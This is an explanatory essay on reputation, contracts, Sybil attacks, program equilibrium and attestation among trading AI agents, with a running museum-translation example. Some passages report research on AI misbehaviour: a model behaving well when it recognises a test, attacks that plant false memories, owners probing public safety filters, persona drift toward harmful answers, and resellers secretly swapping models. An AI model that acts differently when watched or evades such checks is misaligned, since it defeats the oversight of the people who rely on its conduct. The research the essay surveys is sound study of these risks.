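Vouching does not keep out fake identities. If a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it, an attacker that controls three members can admit as many fakes as it likes. Honest members also have to test newcomers simultaneously. Otherwise, in a network of 300 honest members with the same rule, a single weak machine could acquire 100 identities by satisfying three members at a time.

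Without an authority, a network can prevent Sybil attacks only if its members have nearly equal resources, test all identities simultaneously, and require more members to vouch for an identity than there are dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They are even less realistic for AI agents, since some run on a laptop and others have the resources of a data centre.

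An authority that certifies identities could stop Sybil attacks completely. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no way to ensure that each party gets only one certificate, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check. An AI agent's owner would have to attend an in-person check on its behalf.

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation system is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as a system that gives everybody the same score. They considered systems that give each participant one public score, based on a fixed network whose links record past dealings. Such a system is symmetric if the score depends only on the pattern of links, not on who the participants are.

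A badly rated seller can invent a fake participant for every real one and copy all the links between them. The fake version of the best-rated seller then has the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric system must give it the same score.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the proof concerns global scores, which are the same for every observer. It doesn't apply to a system that calculates each score from one participant's point of view. One such method, maximum flow, treats past dealings as pipes, each as wide as the amount of work or money involved, and measures how much could flow between two participants. An attacker can build wide pipes among its own Sybils, but it can widen the pipes from honest participants only by doing real work for them.

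Under maximum flow, no Sybil can score higher than its creator has earned, but many Sybils can each reach that score. A seller that has done 10 hours of honest work could create 100 Sybils, and each might claim 10 hours of help in return. Stannat and colleagues therefore compare an attacker's total gain with the work it has done.

This comparison also led Stannat and colleagues to correct a more pessimistic result from 2011. Sven Seuken and David Parkes had argued that, under three plausible conditions, an attacker could make unlimited gains even with personal scores. They had not properly weighed the attacker's own work against its gains, and they accepted the correction. Stannat and colleagues instead proved narrower impossibility results and found conditions under which an attacker's gain stays in proportion to its contribution.

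A reputation system may limit the damage from an attack and still leave the attack worthwhile. The system in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) limits the harm that each dishonest user can do, but not tightly enough to discourage attackers from creating Sybils (fake identities).

### What it costs to fake a record

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, estimated the cost of Sybil attacks against AI agents. They used 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. Their method works out ratings from payments alone, without reviews.

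Suppose the museum's agent has paid an image-captioning service $40. Another buyer has paid the same service $25 and a translator $30. This connection gives the translator a score of $25 with the museum, the smallest of the three amounts. A dishonest translator can invent buyers that pay it thousands of dollars, since it gets the money back. But an invented buyer counts only if it also pays the captioning service, and the translator doesn't get that money back.

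Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks on 813 buyers. With the best-performing version of their method, Anduin, which relaxes the strict flow limit, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 percent for a standard method that recommends whatever similar buyers use. The provider at the top of Anduin's list was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6 percent of buyers, compared with 3.7 percent for a ranking by number of customers.

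These are large improvements, but the protection grows with the buyer's past spending, and most agents have spent very little. At that rate, misleading a buyer that has spent $50 would cost about $10, which would not deter a seller hoping to steal $200. The method also assumes that the services a buyer already uses are honest. A payment shows that somebody bought a translation, but not whether it was any good. An honest newcomer is still at a disadvantage, because it has no score until a suitable buyer takes a chance on it.

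### The price of a fresh start

The following illustration puts identity resets and stakes into one calculation. A seller earns an honest income of h points per period. It can gain G points once by cheating, after which it takes a new name, earns nothing for n periods and then recovers fully. By cheating it gives up its honest income for the current period and for the n periods after it, so honesty pays if

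h(1 − d^(n+1)) / (1 − d) + any forfeited stake ≥ G

The table uses an honest income of 10 points, a discount factor of 0.95 and a gain from cheating of 60 points.

| Periods without income under a new name | Value of lost honest income | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 37.1 | 22.9 |
| 5 | 53.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 60.3 | none |

The seller stays honest only if cheating would leave it with at least six periods without earnings. The same minimum applies to a seller that plans to cheat again each time it recovers. If the seller can switch to a new name that is as good as its old one, only a stake of 50 points will keep it honest.

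Reputation alone can protect only a limited sum. A seller permanently excluded from trading would lose income worth 200 points, so without a stake it would cheat on any job where cheating gained it more than that. The limit is much lower for an agent that may soon be retired. If its owner has an even chance of retiring it before each new period, the effective discount factor falls to 0.475, and the agent would lose only about 19 points from permanent exclusion.

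Sybils, which are fake identities controlled by one agent, can shorten the time it takes for a new name to be trusted. Suppose this normally takes six periods, but a seller can use Sybils to fake a good record at once for 10 points. The stake needed to deter the seller from cheating then rises from zero to 40 points.

### A good reputation as a temptation

The illustration leaves out the cost of tying money up in a stake. It also treats the gain from cheating as fixed, although a seller with a better reputation usually handles more money. Gatta and colleagues included both effects in their model.

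They describe a seller's reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is its average rating, and the maturity is how much evidence supports that rating. A seller with perfect reviews from three customers has a high level but low maturity. Business increases with both numbers and is zero if either is zero. In their numerical examples, business equals the square root of their product, so a seller with a perfect rating but a maturity of 0.04 attracts only a fifth of the possible business.

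In each period the seller either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the business it handles and chooses how much effort to put in. More effort lowers its current payoff but improves its future ratings. If it cheats, it keeps part of what customers have entrusted to it and restarts from a worse position, for example under a new name.

A better reputation raises the payoff from both honesty and cheating, so it can make a less patient seller more tempted to cheat and a more patient one less tempted. In Gatta and colleagues' basic example, the seller earns a fee of 6 percent, or can take 70 percent of the money it holds by cheating. If customers entrust it with 100 points per period, cheating is worth 70 points, ignoring the cost of effort and anything that happens after a restart. A lifetime of honest fees is worth 60 points with a discount factor of 0.9 and 120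 points with a discount factor of 0.95. If a better reputation doubles the business, all of these payoffs double. The advantage of cheating then grows from 10 points to 20 for the less patient seller, while the advantage of honesty grows from 50 to 100 for the more patient one.

When reputation changes slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if the share a cheat can take is greater than the fee rate divided by (1 − d). Here that threshold is 0.6 for the less patient seller and 1.2 for the more patient one, who cannot exceed it because the share is at most 1. When ratings react faster to recent work, temptation can rise over one range of reputations and fall over another. In either case, a long, spotless record is not enough reason to trust an agent with an unusually large sum. Paying in instalments would help by reducing how much the agent can take at once.

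A stake can change the less patient seller's choice. Suppose the seller must put down 20 points for every 100 points of business, and tying up that money costs it 3 percent per period. Cheating is now worth 50 points instead of 70. Honest income falls from 6 points per period to 5.4, which is worth 54 in total, so honesty becomes the better option.

Stakes work less well when capital is expensive. For the more patient seller, tying up 20 points at 5.5 percent costs 1.1 points per period, or 22 points over time, while the risk of losing the stake takes only 20 points off the gain from cheating. The stake makes cheating slightly more attractive, although honesty remains clearly more profitable. In the limiting case where reputation does not change with each job, Gatta and colleagues proved that a larger stake never turns an honest seller into a cheat, provided that tying up a point costs less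 than the fee on a point of business. They left open what happens when the cost of staking uses up the whole fee.

Honest sellers bear these costs too. Among sellers that never cheat, a higher stake either reduces effort or leaves it unchanged, because a better reputation brings in business that requires a larger deposit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A market can also reduce the burden by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses. Effort tends to fall as a seller's rating improves, because the seller has less left to gain. It tends to rise with maturity, because a good rating attracts more business when plenty of evidence supports it.

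The model also compares two ways of treating an agent that cheats. The market can let it keep its old name, in which case its rating falls but its long record still has some value, or force it to start again with neither its rating nor its record. In the numerical results, a forced restart generally leaves fewer situations in which an agent gains by cheating, which favours expelling cheats over giving them a bad review.

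This conclusion depends on two assumptions that favor expulsion. One is that a new name starts with almost nothing, which fails if Sybils can quickly build it a false record. The other is that nobody delivers bad work by accident. An honest translation agent might leave out a third of the museum's guide because its connection failed. Immediate expulsion would destroy its record too, whereas a small first fine of the kind Ostrom described would not.

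## Theory: contracts, deposits and programs that bind themselves

Fines and expulsion come after the harm is done. A seller can sometimes do better by ruling out cheating in advance, in a way the buyer can check.

The seller's most profitable option is to keep the buyer's money without delivering. A buyer that expects this won't pay, and each side ends up with 1 point. If the seller could make that option impossible, the buyer would pay and each side would get 3 points.

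In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes how a negotiator can gain leverage over an opponent through "the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect it to fight. Similarly, an AI agent whose wallet cannot pay more than $150 can hold out for a lower price, as long as the seller knows about the limit and does not expect the owner to raise it.

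A commitment has to bind anyone who could undo it. An instruction to "always deliver what you have sold" restrains the agent but not its owner, who can delete the instruction after the buyer has paid.

Buyers can also take advantage of sellers without stealing anything. Suppose the museum agrees to pay $200 for a translation. The seller first spends $80 on a glossary of the museum's collection, which is useless to any other customer. The translation itself will cost another $50. Once the glossary is finished, the museum's agent announces that it will pay only $60. The seller can't recover the $80, so it finishes the job because that leaves it $10 better off than walking away, but it loses $70 overall. A seller that expects this will not start the job.

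Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can arise whenever one side bears its costs before it gets the benefit. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of paying a contractor for a house that will take more than a year to build. They argue that AI agents' promises are worth especially little because people can start and shut down the agents at will.

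### How large a penalty has to be

A contract can commit agents to an agreement by requiring any agent that breaks it to pay. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* defines contracting as payments between agents that depend on what each agent does.

Suppose both sides agree that anyone who defects while the other cooperates will give the victim p points. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 − p and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better if p is above 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns p and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if p is above 1. The table shows the payoffs with a penalty of 3 points.

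| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Buyer defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A party that cooperates gets 3 points whatever the other does. This depends on the victim receiving the payment. If the 3 points went to the court instead, the victim would get 0, and two parties that expected each other to defect would still defect.

A penalty deters only as far as the defector expects to pay it. If the chance of enforcement is q, then q × p has to exceed 2. A court that catches half of all defectors needs a penalty above 4 points, and one that catches a tenth needs a penalty above 20. Nobody can pay more than it owns, however, so for an agent with wealth w the full condition is

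q × (the smaller of p and w) > 2

An agent that owns 3 points and has an even chance of escaping the penalty expects to lose at most 1.5 points by defecting, even if the contract sets the penalty at a thousand. It does better by defecting whenever it gains more than that. Fines don't work on an agent that owns nothing, so the right to make contracts is of little use to an agent without property. An owner can deliberately put an agent in this position by emptying its wallet every evening.

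A deposit helps with both parts of the condition, because the holder knows the amount and can keep it without having to find the defector.

In theory, contracts have no special advantage over other ways of sustaining cooperation. Tewolde describes a proof about games with an outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only their own choice. Four mechanisms can each sustain the better outcome: repeated play, reputation, contracts, and a mediator that chooses for players who delegate to it. The proof assumes that the mechanism is in place, which for a contract means that defectors actually pay.

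### What a contract leaves out

The penalty example also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as defecting. They might not agree if the museum withdraws an exhibit overnight, or if the original text contains a wrong date or a joke that doesn't work in Portuguese. Writing a contract that covered every such case would cost more than the translation itself.

Economists call contracts with gaps of this kind incomplete. Earlier theory had shown that detailed contracts can produce efficient results under ideal conditions. But according to UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016), that theory left out incomplete contracts and the problem of parties who cannot observe what others are doing. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work on these two problems.

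One remedy is for the contract to settle who decides when its terms don't cover a situation. *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics* (Vaitilingam, 2016) quotes the chairman of the prize committee, who credited Hart and Holmström with tools for analysing how contracts divide control, property and decisions as well as money. The museum's contract could give the museum the right to judge whether the translation is acceptable. But the museum could then hold up the seller again by rejecting good work until the price came down. People limit this abuse through courts, which ask what the parties meant or what is customary in the trade, and through shared ideas of fair dealing.

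Software creates some gaps that human contracts never had to fill. A contract for services normally assumes that one lasting provider has the skill, owes the work, controls how it is done and collects the money. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, points out that copying can separate these roles. He simulated sixteen providers of route planning, each with one exact copy of its planning program, under three sets of rules:

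- The copy is a new supplier, which owes the work it takes on and keeps the fee.
- The original owner licenses the copy and collects the fee, while a temporary program with no account of its own does the job.
- The original and the copy owe each job jointly. Whichever does it gets paid and releases the other.

The agents completed the same 64 tasks, with identical routes and finishing times, under all three sets of rules, so someone who watched only the work could not have told who was obliged to do it. This matters if the translation agent's owner forks it just after the museum has paid, because the contract must then specify which of the two agents has to deliver. Every task in the simulation succeeded, so it provides no evidence about which rule works best when a job goes wrong.

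### Contracts that carry themselves out

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds money and pays it out when the conditions in its code are met. The museum could put $200 into one that pays the seller if a file arrives by 9 a.m. and otherwise returns the money. If neither owner can alter the program, the contract is a much stronger commitment than an instruction to an agent. It also works without a court and without either side knowing who the other is.

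The program can enforce only what a machine can check. It can check when the file arrived, how long it is and probably whether it is in Portuguese, but a seller could meet all three conditions with fluent nonsense. Gurney's simulated tasks avoid this problem because a program can verify that a route reaches its destination. Automatic contracts therefore work far better for tasks whose results a program can verify. They also enforce mistakes, such as a mistyped deadline, as strictly as the terms the parties intended.

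In ordinary escrow, someone has to decide whether to release the money, and that gives them power over the others. If the buyer has to approve the release, it can withhold the money and ask for a discount. If the money goes to the seller automatically after a day without complaints, a buyer that is slow to check pays even if what it received is worthless. A third party can hear both sides, but it charges a fee and might take a bribe.

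Wyse and colleagues built an automatic and an interpreted contract for language models playing a board game in which players need each other's coloured chips to cross the board. In the automatic version, the players negotiate and a third model, the judge, turns their deal into a list of who supplies chips for which square. Both players must accept the list. The game then collects the chips automatically, and a player that doesn't have them when they are due scores zero. In the interpreted version, the deal stays in ordinary language, and the judge rereads the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covers the proposed move.

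The automatic contract also has to be interpreted, but only once, before the players sign, so a player that disagrees with the interpretation can refuse. Under the plain-language contract, a player may learn how the judge interprets the terms only when it needs a chip. However, the judge can deal with situations that nobody thought to list in the contract.

### Programs that read each other

Many contracts are conditional promises, in which each side agrees to perform if the other does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives another example, a seller's guarantee to match any competitor's price. If every seller offers one, none gains by undercutting the rest, so all can charge as much as a monopolist would. Conditional promises can thus help the parties at the expense of others.

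Programs can make conditional promises without a court, because one program can read another before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to choose on its behalf. Each program can read the other's text. He considered the following program:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
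- Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, both get 3 points. A player that submits anything else faces a program that defects, so it gets at most 1 point. Neither gains by switching, even though they meet only once and have no reputation or deposit to lose. Unlike in the ordinary game, a player that switches to defection causes the other player's program to defect too.

Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He proved that the method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the score the others could hold it to, which is 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. These outcomes can be lopsided. For example, one program could cooperate 60 percent of the time with a partner that always cooperates, averaging 3.8 points while the partner averages 1.8. The partner would accept this because the alternative is 1 point.

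The equilibrium is also very fragile. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a researcher who works on such programs, said that an extra space is enough to break it, as is writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. In an early tournament, many programs checked whether their opponent contained a particular word. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winner contained the right words but defected.

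*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead of comparing the programs' texts. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on proving that the other will cooperate, which seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they do cooperate. Consider the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This argument can be formalized in the programs' own logic, so that logic can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem guarantees that whenever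 a logical system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. A proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended this result to programs that limit how long they search for a proof, provided the limit is high enough.

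Small changes to the rule can change whether programs cooperate. Suppose two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect. If their searches are long enough, each proves that the other will defect and so defects itself, even though this rule seems friendlier than FairBot's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when a program with this rule meets one that defects unless it can prove cooperation, the first cooperates and the second defects. Unconditional cooperation is also risky. Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot was wasteful because it cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so they designed PrudentBot, which exploits such programs but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

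These programs are a few lines long, whereas an AI agent's choices depend on billions of weights. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. A program can simulate its opponent instead of proving what it will do, but if both programs do this, they will simulate each other forever.

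*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple solution. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, they go through about twenty levels of simulation on average before one cooperates without simulating, and every copy above it then cooperates too. Against this program, always defecting earns 1.2 points on average, while cooperating earns 3. The method resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

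With three or more players, each simulation can start several others, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they agree on when to stop. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support everything that Tennenholtz's method can.

To simulate the seller, the museum's agent would need the seller's weights, instructions and memory. Few owners would hand these over, and the owner of an agent built on a closed model does not have the weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, suggest that agents could instead exchange short, readable programs that they write to make the decision for them. They asked language models to predict from a program's code whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.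 The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names and comments gave no clues. That model dates from 2025, and programs written to mislead would be harder to predict.

### Cooperating with a near-copy

Two agents might not need to read each other's programs to cooperate if they had a trustworthy measure of how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) showed that a single number can be a sufficient measure.

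In one of its examples, each owner picks a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the measured difference between the agents is at or below that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. A lone defector gets 4 points instead of the usual 5. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3 points. If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent defects 20 percent of the time. But the gap also makes the other agent defect 10 percent of the time, so the first owner's average payoff falls to 2.9.

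With the usual 5 points for a lone defector, the same move would raise its payoff to 3.08, so the measure would have to react at least twice as strongly to the gap to remove both owners' incentive to deviate. In general, the right measure can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the programs, but someone has to produce a measurement that owners can't fake.

In this example, owners cooperate because any difference between their agents would provoke defection. Philosophers disagree about whether similarity is a reason to cooperate when nobody can detect or punish a difference. Suppose two instances of one model work for different owners and play a single round at the same time. In past tests, they made the same choice 90 percent of the time.

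Evidential decision theory judges an action by what someone who takes it should expect to happen. An instance that cooperates should expect its near-copy to cooperate 90 percent of the time, for an expected score of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. An instance that defects should expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 points. Cooperating has the higher expected score whenever the two instances make the same choice more than about 71 percent of the time.

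Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes. Neither instance's choice affects the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other does, so the theory recommends defecting. Defenders of cooperation reply that near-copies who reason this way usually get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. A causal theorist can accept this and still maintain that cooperating only loses points once the other's choice is fixed.

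Barasz and colleagues trace the case for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it "superrationality". They also cite Ken Binmore, who considered cooperation irrational even for programs that could read each other's code.

The evidential argument depends heavily on the 90 percent figure, and instances with opposing instructions may choose differently despite their shared weights. Program equilibrium avoids the dispute because submitting a different program actually changes what the other program does.

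### Checking what is running

Reading a seller's program or measuring its similarity is useless if the seller then runs something else. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a model that someone has tampered with. Attestation, which is technical proof that a stated program or model is the one actually running, addresses this problem. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how it works:

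1. The program loads into a protected area of a computer, shielded from the rest of the machine. The system computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The program receives an input and produces an output.
3. The system signs a document containing the program's fingerprint and a second fingerprint of the input and output. The chip maker or cloud provider vouches for the signing key.
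4. The customer checks the signature and compares both fingerprints with its own calculations.

Jin and colleagues used this to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a public safety filter, without revealing the agent. They tried altering the filter, the signed document and the reply, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. Running the agent and filter this way took 25 to 38 percent longer, and the computer cost about eighteen times as much per hour as a basic one.

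The proof covers less than a customer might think. One of the filters caught only 54 percent of unsafe messages in tests, and a dishonest owner can study a public filter to find ways around it. The language model ran on its provider's computers, outside the protected area, so customers had to trust the provider. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence also depends on the quality of the hardware and trust in its manufacturer.

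Some designs check more of the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that attests the model, the agent's code and the user's input together. In a simulation, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compared an agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved version before letting it run. It checked only the first agent to receive a request, so an approved translation agent could pass the museum's job to an unapproved one.

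Even a complete attestation does not show what a model will do. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change their behaviour without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game (leaving aside players that choose at random). In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Testing has the same weakness, because an agent can behave well when it recognises a test. The museum's agent could test a seller's model on small jobs and then use attestation to confirm that the same model was handling the real job. This would stop an owner from swapping models after the test, but a model that could tell the two kinds of job apart could still behave differently on the real one.

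Attestation also can't show how many different sellers there are, since every copy of a program has the same fingerprint. Any change to a program produces a new fingerprint, so agents that cooperated only with exact matches would stop cooperating after a routine update, much as Tennenholtz's program does after an extra space. A list of approved versions would avoid this, but someone would have to decide whether each new version still deserved the trust placed in the old one.

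## Whether an AI agent stays the same agent

An update gives a program a new fingerprint, but the agent that runs on it usually keeps its name and ratings. If the translation agent earned two hundred good reviews with one model and its owner has since installed a cheaper one, the reviews that the museum's agent finds will describe the earlier model's work.

Hu and colleagues argue that better rating systems can't solve this problem because AI agents lack the lasting identity that reputation requires. In their view, a high score belongs to a name and is a poor guide to what the agent using that name will do next. They consider such scores worse than useless, because people who believe them will give those agents more important work.

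### Eight conditions for reputation

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. Customers judge what a seller does and record their judgements. The record affects who hires the seller next, and customers then judge the new work. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for this loop, which fall into three groups.

| Purpose | Condition | What it means for a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the seller | Persistent identity | The seller that earned the ratings is the one taking the next order |
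| | Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive |
| Predicting its conduct | Behavioural continuity | Past work is a guide to future work |
| | Iteration | The same seller keeps trading |
| | Observability | Others can find out what the seller did |
| Correcting its conduct | Memory | Both the seller and its customers retain what happened |
| | Sanction sensitivity | The seller suffers from losing its good name |
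| | Social learning | Other sellers see the punishment and behave better |

People meet most of these conditions because they have bodies. A dishonest human translator can't easily become someone else, and also remembers losing a customer and dislikes it. Hu and colleagues cite brain scans in which social exclusion activated a region also involved in physical pain.

### Four features that get in the way

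Because an agent's parts can be replaced, Hu and colleagues distinguish its container from its configuration. The container is whatever others use to identify the agent, such as a registered name, a wallet or a web address. The configuration is the model, instructions, tools and memory, which determine what the agent does. Ratings attach to the container, but the owner can change the configuration without customers noticing. Some researchers have compared agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers. Hu and colleagues reply that aircraft differ because inspectors can examine them and owners must have them recertified after modifications.

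An agent's persona, the character it presents, can also change. Developers train a model to act as a helpful assistant, but the same weights can produce many other characters. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Deshpande and colleagues in which assigning a persona to a model made its output up to six times as toxic.

An AI agent's memory can be removed. A note about the museum's complaint may lead the agent to apologise and promise to do better, but it loses the lesson if someone deletes the note. Outsiders can also tamper with memory. In one attack that Hu and colleagues describe, ordinary queries planted false memories with a success rate of 98.2 percent.

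Finally, copying an agent takes almost no effort. An operator can therefore escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name (the problem of "cheap pseudonyms"), or run many copies that pose as independent agents (a Sybil attack). A rival can also train its own model to imitate a trusted agent's answers, then alter that model and benefit from the resemblance.

The title *Dissociative Identity* refers to a disorder in which a person has two or more distinct identity states, with gaps in memory between them. The law has never settled on how to treat these states. Some courts and scholars have treated each one as a separate person, some have treated them as symptoms, and others have held the body responsible whichever state was in control. Hu and colleagues expect agents to be a harder case because they lack even a shared body. But much of this legal debate is about whether someone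 deserves blame, while the museum mainly needs to know whether its translation will arrive.

### A trusted name with another model behind it

Some businesses already swap the model behind a trusted name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often at a discount or in countries that the official services exclude. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers.

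Zhang and colleagues tested three popular resellers closely. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's official service for Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84 percent right, while the resellers' versions, sold under the same name, got about 37 percent. The researchers also used a test that identifies a model from its answers to carefully chosen questions. Of the 24 resold models, 11 failed it and another three differed substantially from the official version. This test gives probabilities rather than proof, and the results cover only these three resellers. Still, many customers probably paid for one model and received another.

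Customers have some ways to catch a service that uses a different model from the one it names. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that looks for replies the named model would be unlikely to write. It needs 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents. When a different model wrote a tenth of the replies, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 7 percent of the time. The tester needs a copy of the named model for comparison, so the method suits open-weight models. It does not check the agent's instructions, tools or memory.

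### How unstable agents are

Hu and colleagues also argue that providers regularly update their models without telling customers, but they cite no measurements of how often this happens or how much behaviour changes. A statement from OpenAI supports part of the claim. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch models for individual messages within a conversation when the subject was sensitive. Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, though users who didn't ask could easily miss the switch.

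A new model may keep some of the behaviour of the one it replaces. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's model partway through a series of sessions, and the new model picked up some of the old one's behaviour from the history it received. The effect was strongest with the full history, considerably weaker when the researchers removed the old model's reasoning, and usually weaker still when they supplied only a summary. An owner who keeps full records therefore preserves some of the agent's habits, including any bad ones.

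The best evidence for persona drift comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They measured how far the internal activity of three open-weight models moved from its usual pattern for a helpful assistant during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant pattern when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted a long way when the user sought emotional support or pressed them about their own nature. They gave more harmful answers when they were further from the pattern.

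The translation agent's work is much closer to the second kind of conversation. The drift also seems to be mostly a reaction to the user. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was. Lu and colleagues also kept the internal activity of two of the models within its normal range, which cut harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

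Hu and colleagues anticipate this kind of fix and answer that a self that engineers have to maintain is only a setting its operators control. They may be right about selves, but a buyer doesn't need the agent to have one as long as it behaves predictably.

Two of their other sources are weaker than they suggest. One is Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), which they cite for the claim that agents drift measurably even when nobody changes their configuration. Its figures, including a fall in task success from 87 to 51 percent, come from simulated workflows rather than agents at work.

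They also cite *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) as the strongest evidence that agents can't keep a stable identity. Perrier and Bennett gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, a name and a role. It scored zero in all five experiments for stating the name and role as defined, but got full marks in three for keeping a stable identity and goals across sessions. Perrier and Bennett caution that the zero does not mean "a total lack of identity".

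What an agent says about its identity depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave three versions of GPT-5.6 stored files describing 16 invented identities. When asked directly for its name and its "parent" (the identity it descended from), the agent gave both correctly in all 48 combinations of version and identity. When asked to describe itself in four sentences, it gave its name in 14 cases and its parent in one. In a follow-up with eight identities, explicitly asking for these details raised the number of self-descriptions that included the parent from none to seven.

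A trading partner would care more about whether agents act on the values in their files. Another AI model scored the agents on new decisions that tested this, and the three versions averaged between 56 and 83 points out of 100. These scores are rough, since a second judge that marked half of the full test gave overall scores 12.5 points lower. The results suggest that a stored identity influences an agent's conduct but doesn't reliably control it.

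### Where a model draws the boundary of its self

A model's idea of what it is depends partly on what people tell it. Hu and colleagues describe experiments from *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) that varied whether a model identified with a single instance, its weights, a persona, or the whole system of model and tools. Changing what a model identified with altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. The models' descriptions of themselves also shifted towards what an interviewer expected.

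Hu and colleagues conclude that there is no core self for a reputation to describe. Douglas and colleagues are more hopeful and recommend helping AI systems develop coherent, cooperative ideas of themselves. If designers can influence what an AI system identifies with, they might choose an identity that suits trade. An instance that identifies only with its current conversation has little to lose once the conversation ends. One that identifies with its weights might want to protect a record that all its copies share, but it might also help those copies against everyone else.

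Neither effect would be dependable at present. Perrault and Wilder (2026) warn in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that reputation may be harder to sustain if agents don't care about the standing of their future continuations. In their experiments, changing a task's framing or the suggested role could dramatically alter how current models behaved.

### Firms keep their names when their staff leave

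Firms also consist of replaceable parts. A translation company can keep a good name for a century, even though everyone who earned it has retired or died. The economist David Kreps explained this in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) by treating the name as something its owner can sell. Even an owner about to retire then has a reason to stay honest.

Suppose the translation agent's owner plans to leave the business after one last job and could steal $200 on it. If a buyer would pay $1,000 for the name with a clean record, and nothing for it after a theft, stealing would leave the owner $800 worse off. The prospect of a sale deters theft only if the buyer would hear about the theft before paying. It doesn't require the agent to care about the name, or even to remember earning it.

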